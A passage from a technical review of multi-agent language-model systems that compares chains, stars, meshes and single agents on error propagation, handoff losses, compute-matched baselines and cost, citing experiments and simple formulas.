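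Yu, Lu and colleagues also built a model that predicts how far errors will spread. For each agent, they measured how much an error in its input changed its output, then combined these effects along the paths between agents. The predicted ranking of the experimental conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A similar analysis helped them choose one agent to receive passages retrieved for the question. On all three models they tested, this gave better accuracy and used fewer tokens than supplying the passages to the first agents.

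To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to change one condition at a time in the same pipeline. They could plant the same errors and let the analyst either open the filing or read only the researcher's text. If the errors disappear when the analyst has the filing, access to the source explains the difference. They could then replace the company's costs with facts the model already knows, and the planted errors with ones the model made itself. They would also need to track specific true and false claims to the end, because an average score can improve just because agents write less.

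### Repeated claims and central agents

The route that messages take also affects how an error spreads. Besides chains, researchers have studied stars, in which one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and meshes, in which agents read each other's messages directly. Xie and colleagues describe all three with one formula:

```
s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]
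```

The term s_i(t) is the probability that agent i accepts a false claim in round t, and j stands for each agent whose messages agent i reads. An agent that repeats the claim convinces a reader with probability β in one round. An agent that accepts the claim drops it with probability δ. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one message convinces agent i, which is one minus the probability that they all fail.

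If β is 0.37, an agent that reads the claim in one message accepts it with probability 0.37. If it reads the claim in four messages, the probability rises to 1 − 0.63⁴, or 0.84. A mistake can therefore gain apparent support without any new evidence, because the formula treats each repetition as a separate attempt to convince the reader, even if all four agents copied the claim from the same place.

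The formula predicts that when few agents have accepted the claim, it will multiply if βρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius ρ depends only on which agents read whose messages. For five agents, it is 4 in a mesh where every agent reads every other, 2 in a star with messages in both directions, and 0 in a one-way chain. A chain can still carry an error to the final answer, because each agent only has to pass it on once.

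To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many others repeated it over five rounds. They estimated β at 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. The formula fitted the results closely, but this is weak evidence for it because it has two adjustable numbers and only had to match four points for each shape. Agents also have no reason to reject a codeword, though they might reject a false claim.

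The false notice about the data source was a more realistic test. Xie and colleagues put it in the first agent's instructions in six common frameworks, each with three or four agents. In chains, the agents adopted it one after another. In stars, it spread suddenly once the central agent adopted it, and in meshes it reached every agent within three steps. It eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and an average of 89% in the sixth. Some of the agent teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer didn't reliably stop the error. Instructions strongly influence models, so an error in an ordinary message might spread less.

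In star-shaped teams, an error that started with the central agent reached 100% of the team in both frameworks tested. An error that started with a worker reached 16% of the team in one framework and 10% in the other. An orchestrator is in the central position because it sends instructions to every worker. The manager in a tree of summarizers only receives reports, so its mistakes go straight into the final answer but don't mislead the workers.

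Chataigner and colleagues also found that the central agent had the most influence. With Qwen3-8B, a biased answer from the center changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions. Biased answers from up to three of the four outer agents had almost no effect on the center's final decisions, and biased answers from all four changed about 13.5% of them.

Their results for meshes look very different from Xie and colleagues'. Meshes were among the designs that the planted answers affected least, while chains were among the most affected. When five Qwen3-8B agents all read one another's answers, few decisions changed unless four of the agents gave the biased answer, and even then only 12% did. The agents had all seen the person's details and given their own answers before reading anyone else's, whereas the agents that received the false notice had no earlier answers to weigh against it. A majority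 vote then decided the result. Repetition can therefore also strengthen a correct answer, if most agents begin with one.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. They corrected the error at the second, fourth or sixth step and found averages of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of false context before the correction, respectively. This measures how much material the agents have to revise but doesn't show that they revise it less successfully after a later correction.

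### Doing the same step more than once

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared a chain, a star and a mesh on a 12-step task. Each step updated a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9 by fixed rules, and the result was the input for the next step. In the chain, one agent carried out each step. In the star, four agents did the same step and a judge decided the result. In the mesh, four agents did the step, read each other's answers, revised their own and voted. All three ran on Qwen2.5-7B.

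The table gives averages over 100 runs. Total error is the distance between the calculated number and the correct one, added up over all 12 steps. The last column shows how much the final number changed when the researchers altered the input number by 15.

| Shape | Agent calls per step | Total error | Change in final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 238 |
| Star | 5 | 1,184 | 444 |
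| Mesh | 8 | 1,241 | 247 |

The star and the mesh made much smaller errors than the chain, but they also did every step several times. All three designs pass the result through 12 steps in order, so the star is a chain with four attempts and a judge at each step. The experiment shows that repeating a step and comparing the answers can stop errors from building up, but not that a star is better than a chain when both make the same number of calls.

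Parks and Alharthi explain the improvement as averaging. If k agents make random, independent errors, the average of their answers has a typical error √k times smaller than one agent's. Four agents should therefore halve the error, and the observed reductions were by factors of 1.77 and 1.69. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of c, the factor becomes

```
√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))
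```

When c is 1, all the agents make identical errors and the factor is 1, so extra agents don't help. The star's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. That is surprisingly low for four copies of one model, but the formula doesn't account for the judge's ability to recalculate the answer.

The star reacted most strongly to the altered input, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because the correct final number would usually change too. Two runs with the same input can also differ by chance. The figures don't separate these effects from real errors.

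The benefit of repeated attempts doesn't automatically carry over to a tree of summarizers. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the agents in a tree usually work on different subtasks, so they provide no redundancy. In the example novel, only worker 7 reads the passage that introduces Marta. If it calls her the notary's daughter instead of the doctor's, the other 63 workers can't outvote it.

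Two workers could read each chunk, but that would double the reading, and copies of the same model might misread the passage in the same way. A gate could instead compare worker 7's report with chunk 7 before the merge, when the checker has only 8,000 tokens of source text to read. Singh and Pawar recommend gates at every merge in branching designs, but tested them only in a chain.

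## When splitting the work beats a single agent

Every handoff can drop facts or pass on errors, so splitting the work helps only if its benefits outweigh this damage. It is hard to tell whether they do, because a team of agents usually also gets more computation than the single agent it is compared with.

### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base the case for a single agent on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team computes from C. Then

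```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

where I is mutual information. Processing C can preserve what it reveals about the answer or lose some of it, but can't add to it. For example, the 64 workers' messages can't contain any real evidence about Marta that isn't in the novel.

The same applies to accuracy. Suppose a manager that reads only M is right 80% of the time. An agent with C could write the same messages itself and then follow the manager's procedure, so it could be right 80% of the time too. The best possible agent with C is therefore at least as good as the best possible agent with M.

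Real models fall short of the best possible agent, and they can overlook evidence in the full text. A message that adds no information can then lead to a better answer by making that evidence easier to find. Tran and Kiela allow for this. Their proof assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly and that the team has no other source of information. If a worker searches the web and the single agent doesn't, the theorem no longer applies.

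### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team, all with the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons. In the sequential team, which is the closest to a chain, a planner divides the question into steps, workers take the steps in turn, and a final agent writes the answer. In the debate, two agents answer the question and criticize each other's answers before a third decides. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

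The questions came from two multi-hop datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
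| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With limits of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average score. At the larger limits, the sequential team scored about four points lower, while the debate came within a point. With no limit, the single agent usually scored slightly higher than the sequential team on MuSiQue across several versions of Gemini.

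At a limit of 100 tokens, which is too low for useful reasoning, the sequential team's lead came mostly from the Gemini models. The team led by about 13 points with Gemini and only two with the other models. Gemini follows the limits loosely, and several calls produced more visible reasoning than one call under the same nominal limit, so the team probably did more thinking than the single agent.

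On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points higher in a debate than as a single agent at every token limit from 500 up. The gap shrank to three points or less when the single agent's prompt told it to compare several interpretations of the question first.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning and considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. The extra reasoning sometimes uncovered an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often it led the team away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the team got wrong, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

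In tests with Qwen3-30B, Tran and Kiela also damaged the context on purpose. The single agent still did better when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential team did better at 70%. Since the team worked from damaged text too, it can't have had more information than the single agent, so it must have made better use of what was left. But few real documents are missing 70% of their words. Tran and Kiela also tried adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is more like giving a model a long book, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

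### Three kinds of loss

Xu and colleagues make the case for splitting. They divide the damage in a one-level tree into three parts:

- The task loss is what even perfect reports and a perfect merge would miss, because the answer depends on links between chunks.
- The merging loss is what the actual manager gets wrong when it receives perfect reports.
- The model loss comes from the workers' mistakes in reading their own chunks.

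Each part is a ratio of scores, and the ratios multiply. If a tree keeps 90% of the ideal score after the task loss, 95% of that after merging and 80% of that after the workers' mistakes, it keeps 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%, of the ideal score. Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio gives three losses that sum to the total loss.

A single agent avoids the first two losses but has to read a much longer text. If chunks have a fixed size and each extra chunk adds only a limited loss, the tree's total loss grows at most in proportion to the length of the input. If the single agent's loss grows faster than that, the tree must have the smaller loss once the input is long enough.

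However, the tree may overtake the single agent only when both have become useless. Suppose a loss of L leaves a fraction e^(−L) of the ideal score, and that for a text of n chunks the single agent's loss is 0.01n² and the tree's is 0.08n. The losses are equal at eight chunks, where each design keeps 53% of the ideal score. At 64 chunks the tree is far ahead, but it keeps only 0.6%.

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the work helped with finding numbers in a list, summarizing, and answering two sets of questions. It made little difference to looking up a value by its key. That task needs no links between chunks, and the workers could do it well at any chunk size.

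Splitting the work didn't help with inferring characters from long dialogue scripts, where the clues are spread across so many chunks that the manager would need nearly the whole script to combine them. Smaller chunks can't fix this, because they reduce the workers' mistakes but not the task loss. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens gave Llama 3.1 70B mixed, mostly small gains across the tasks.

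The strongest model in these tests was GPT-4o, from 2024. Current models can find stated facts in much longer texts, so splitting probably helps less with simple questions now. The experiments also used a method that is still useful for choosing a chunk size with little testing. The researchers tried each size on ten documents and used the best one for the rest. In five of six pairings of model and task, this gave the same score as testing every size on every document. The best sizes ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

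### How long a task must be

Xu and colleagues show that a crossover can exist but don't calculate where it falls. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* calculates this for a chain, using the example of an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time, where a mistake at any step spoils the result.

If a step succeeds with probability p, its loss is −ln p, so the losses of all the steps add up. In the example, the loss depends on c, the number of tokens in the agent's context:

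```
loss per step = 0.002 + 0.000005c
```

The task description takes 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. At step 1, a single agent has 1,400 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.009, so it fails about 0.9% of the time. At step 50, it has 21,000 tokens and fails about 10% of the time.

A chain can instead start a new agent every few steps. Each new agent receives the task description and a 300-token summary from the previous one, and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02. For 50 transactions, the formula gives these results:

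| Design | Loss from steps | Loss from handoffs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.90 | 0 | 5.5% |
| New agent every step | 0.52 | 0.98 | 22% |
| New agent every five steps | 0.72 | 0.18 | 41% |

In a 50-step task, starting a new agent at every step keeps the contexts short but requires 49 handoffs. Starting one every five steps requires only nine, and the contexts are still short enough to avoid most of the damage from long contexts.

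Let λ be the loss added by each token of context, k the tokens added per step, s the length of the summary and h the loss per handoff. One-step agents do better than a single agent when the number of steps L satisfies

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

With these values the right-hand side is 21.5, so one-step agents do better than a single agent once the task reaches 22 steps. Five-step agents do better from eight steps. For a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is 4.5 here. If the handoff penalty h is 0.05 instead of 0.02, one-step agents don't do better until the task reaches 52 steps.

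If the loss per step doesn't depend on the length of the context, λ is zero and splitting never helps, because handoffs only add losses. Tran and Kiela's proof assumes this. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how quickly a model gets worse as its context fills up.

Very long tasks need almost perfect handoffs. The paper cites work by Meyerson and colleagues, who solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake by giving each step to a new agent and taking votes. Each agent received the exact position of every disk. With a loss of 0.02 per handoff, a chain this long would almost certainly fail, however good the votes were.

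### Testing the prediction

The numbers in the ledger example are illustrative, but *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also reports an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, worked through ledgers generated by a program. Some transactions canceled an earlier transaction or released money it had held, but included only the earlier transaction's number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note from the previous agent. The chain started a new agent every five transactions.

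The single agent failed on 2.7% of transactions when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. The researchers combined these rates across context lengths with a separate measurement of the handoff loss to predict how often each design would succeed. A run counted as a success if the agents handled every transaction other than percentage fees correctly and passed on the balance unchanged in every note. The table covers 100 ledgers of each length.

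| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain also reached the correct final balance more often than the single agent. With 20 transactions, it did so in 64% of ledgers, compared with 49% for the single agent. With 100 transactions, the chain was correct in 10% of ledgers and the single agent in none, so neither was accurate enough for accounting work at that length.

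The predictions for the chain are impressive because the researchers made them without using the chain's results. The predictions for the single agent are less impressive because the curve came from the same runs. The researchers also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished. They predicted that the chain would overtake the single agent at ten transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but the shortest ledgers had 20, so the experiment didn't test the crossover. The estimated handoff loss was 0.036, with a range from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't establish that handoffs did any harm.

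The ledger is also an unusually easy task to hand over. Cancellations reached back at most 12 transactions, and the researchers told each agent to list the last 12 in its note, along with the balance and any money still on hold. A worker reading a novel has no such list of what later workers will need.

An earlier test with the same model shows how much the curve depends on the task. The model had to solve short arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text and write each result on a line in a fixed format. It got the number wrong in 5.5% of cases with no added text and in 6% with the most. It always used the required format with no added text, but failed to use it in 25.5% of cases with the most. Whether the model got worse therefore depends on whether a correct number in the wrong format counts as a failure. Repeating the format instruction next to the question might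 fix this without splitting the work.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one design, independent workers attempted the task and a program simply joined their outputs. In another, a central manager assigned the work and checked the results. In a third, the agents discussed the task as equals until they agreed.

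The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with each team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent workers | Central manager | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +74% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
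| PlanCraft (planning in *Minecraft*) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, independent workers gained 2% and the team with a manager lost 19%. Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

The financial questions divide easily. One agent can study company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations, and the manager can then combine their findings. A single agent making a wall in *Minecraft*, by contrast, looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. The team with a manager gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate workers, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing. Their discussion used up effort that the crafting worker needed.

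The best-known figures from this work are for error amplification, which Kim and colleagues put at 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for a team with a central manager. They estimated how much extra work the agents' failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The figures are not ratios of wrong answers, since the single agent failed 53% of tasks on average and even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. Independent workers failed 63% of tasks, 1.2 times as many as the single agent, and the team with a manager failed about as often as the single agent. The result is still a good reason to have someone check the workers' reports, but a much weaker one than it seems from the amplification figures alone.

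Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Most of the table fits this, but discussion helped on Workbench, where the single agent was well above that level. The paper covers only six benchmarks, and the statistical support is weaker than it implies. The evidence that a strong single agent reduces the benefit of adding agents didn't hold up under stricter tests. The result that held up best was that teams do better where single agents do better, which mostly reflects how hard the tasks are.

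The fitted model picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations of language model and benchmark, but it was much worse at predicting success rates on a new benchmark. A developer with an unfamiliar task should probably trust a small trial more than the 45% rule.

Within a team, the workers' ability seems to matter more than the manager's. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak manager did better on web research than teams with weak workers and a strong manager.

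### More agents, more samples or more thinking

A team can beat a single agent because its agents communicate, or simply because it makes more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates these effects by comparing three ways to use extra computation:

- More samples: a model answers the same question several times independently, and the most common answer wins.
- More thinking: one agent reasons for longer.
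- More agents: at least one call reads what another has written.

Only the last involves coordination. The difference between a team and a single quick answer is therefore the sum of two parts:

```
team − single answer = (team − best without communication)
                     + (best without communication − single answer)
```

Here the best system without communication gets the same budget as the team, while the single answer uses much less. In one set of results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyzed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote on the agents' opening answers, before they read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate's 4.5-point advantage over a single answer therefore came from having five attempts, and the debating itself lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

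The vote can't have used more computation than the debate, because the opening answers were part of the debate. If a method without coordination does as well as a team while using no more computation, then coordination didn't help. Showing that coordination does help requires the team to beat a method that used at least as much computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this approach to nine published comparisons. Of 123 cases where a team beat a single quick answer, 53 lost their lead when the single agent could take several samples. Only 15 of those 53 leads had been large enough to rule out chance. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents given several samples or a matched budget. The nine comparisons are not a representative selection, since six were designed to question the value of teams. They also include the results from Tran and Kiela and from Kim and colleagues,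 so this analysis is only partly new evidence.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* reports that one large gain in the audit came from dividing a task by hand. The task was to work through investors' transactions buried in long price tables. An expert assigned each investor's transactions to separate agents for extraction and calculation, and an ordinary program coordinated them. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 with several samples to 96.5, while the cost rose by only 16%. Systems that designed their own teams gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the expert's system had tools that the system it was compared with lacked, so the division of work may not explain the whole gain. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the same design, perhaps because it made too many mistakes even with a short context.

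In a new experiment in the paper, five Llama 3.1 8B agents debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for three rounds. Each debate took 15 calls, but the later calls included the other agents' messages, so it used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens. All five debating agents ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

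All the agents in that test had the same information, so they had nothing new to tell each other. In a second test, each agent received four shared clues that pointed to a wrong answer and two private clues that pointed to the right one. Debating raised the score to 18.2%, from 7.7% for a vote among five agents that couldn't communicate. But guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the clues scored 92.5% using a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. The debating agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of cases.

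This second test is closer to the novel, where each worker has a chunk that the others can't see. The workers have to communicate, and a vote can't replace their messages. But a single agent that can read everything will be hard to beat as long as it can use what it reads.

Voting over more samples can't remove a mistake they all share, and one agent may keep making the same mistake however long it thinks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives the example of a step that fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. If the correlation comes from a common cause that affects every attempt, the failure rate of a large vote levels off at 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%. Longer thinking is the better use of a large budget only if it can bring the failure rate below that.

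### Tokens and time

Splitting can save a lot of input when the agent works in many steps. In the ledger experiment, the single agent reprocessed its whole growing context for every transaction. With 100 transactions, it took in about 2 million tokens, while the chain took in 200,000. At $8 per million tokens, that is $16 compared with $1.60, before any discount for repeated text. This saving doesn't apply to the novel, because a single agent can answer the question about Marta in one call and so reads the text only once.

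The chain reduced input tokens but not output tokens. With 20 transactions, it generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. With 100 transactions, the totals were almost equal because the single agent reasoned for longer as its context grew. The comparison at 100 transactions is a fairer test of the chain because both systems generated similar amounts of text.

Teams that discuss their work take more turns. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, a team with a manager took 27.7, and a team that combined a manager with discussion took 44.3. The researchers say they gave every design the same number of reasoning tokens. But they also report that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as the team with a manager, although the two had nearly the same success rate. Both statements can be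 true only if the researchers counted tokens differently in each.

More turns don't always take more time, since some of them can run in parallel. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to say whether they report the total time of all the calls or the time the user waits. If 64 workers each take ten seconds, the total is 640 seconds, but a tree can collect their reports after about ten. The agents in the ledger chain can't run in parallel because each has to wait for the previous one's note.

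### One agent that clears its own context

In the ledger model, a new agent helps only because it starts with a short context. A single agent could get the same benefit by replacing its context with a summary. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives the example of context folding, in which one agent removes each finished subtask from its context before it continues. In the model, this counts as a form of splitting, and the agent loses as much from a poor summary as a chain does from a poor message.

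A recursive language model keeps the input outside its context, as data in a program, and writes code to search the text and call a model on selected parts. Those calls do the job of workers, but the recursive model can choose the parts after it knows what it is looking for, like the file-searching agent that Belcak and colleagues tested.

Such an agent, or a current model that reads the whole text in one call, is a much stronger baseline for judging a fixed chain or tree than the truncated input used in 2024. But Yen and colleagues found that long context windows still work much better for finding a stated fact than for following a long series of changes.

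In the ledger model, the curve for finding a fact is now nearly flat, while the curve for following changes is still steep. A single agent should therefore look up what Marta inherits. To work out who owns the mill after 60 sales and bequests, it makes sense to reset the context along the way, whether or not the next call counts as a new agent. An agent that can write code can instead extract each transfer into a list and use a program to work out the owner.

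Developers can measure both sides of this trade-off for their own task by testing how fast one agent's errors increase as its context fills up and how much worse an agent does when it starts from a summary. The ledger experiment took 40,600 calls to a small model, cost about ten dollars and finished in 27 minutes.
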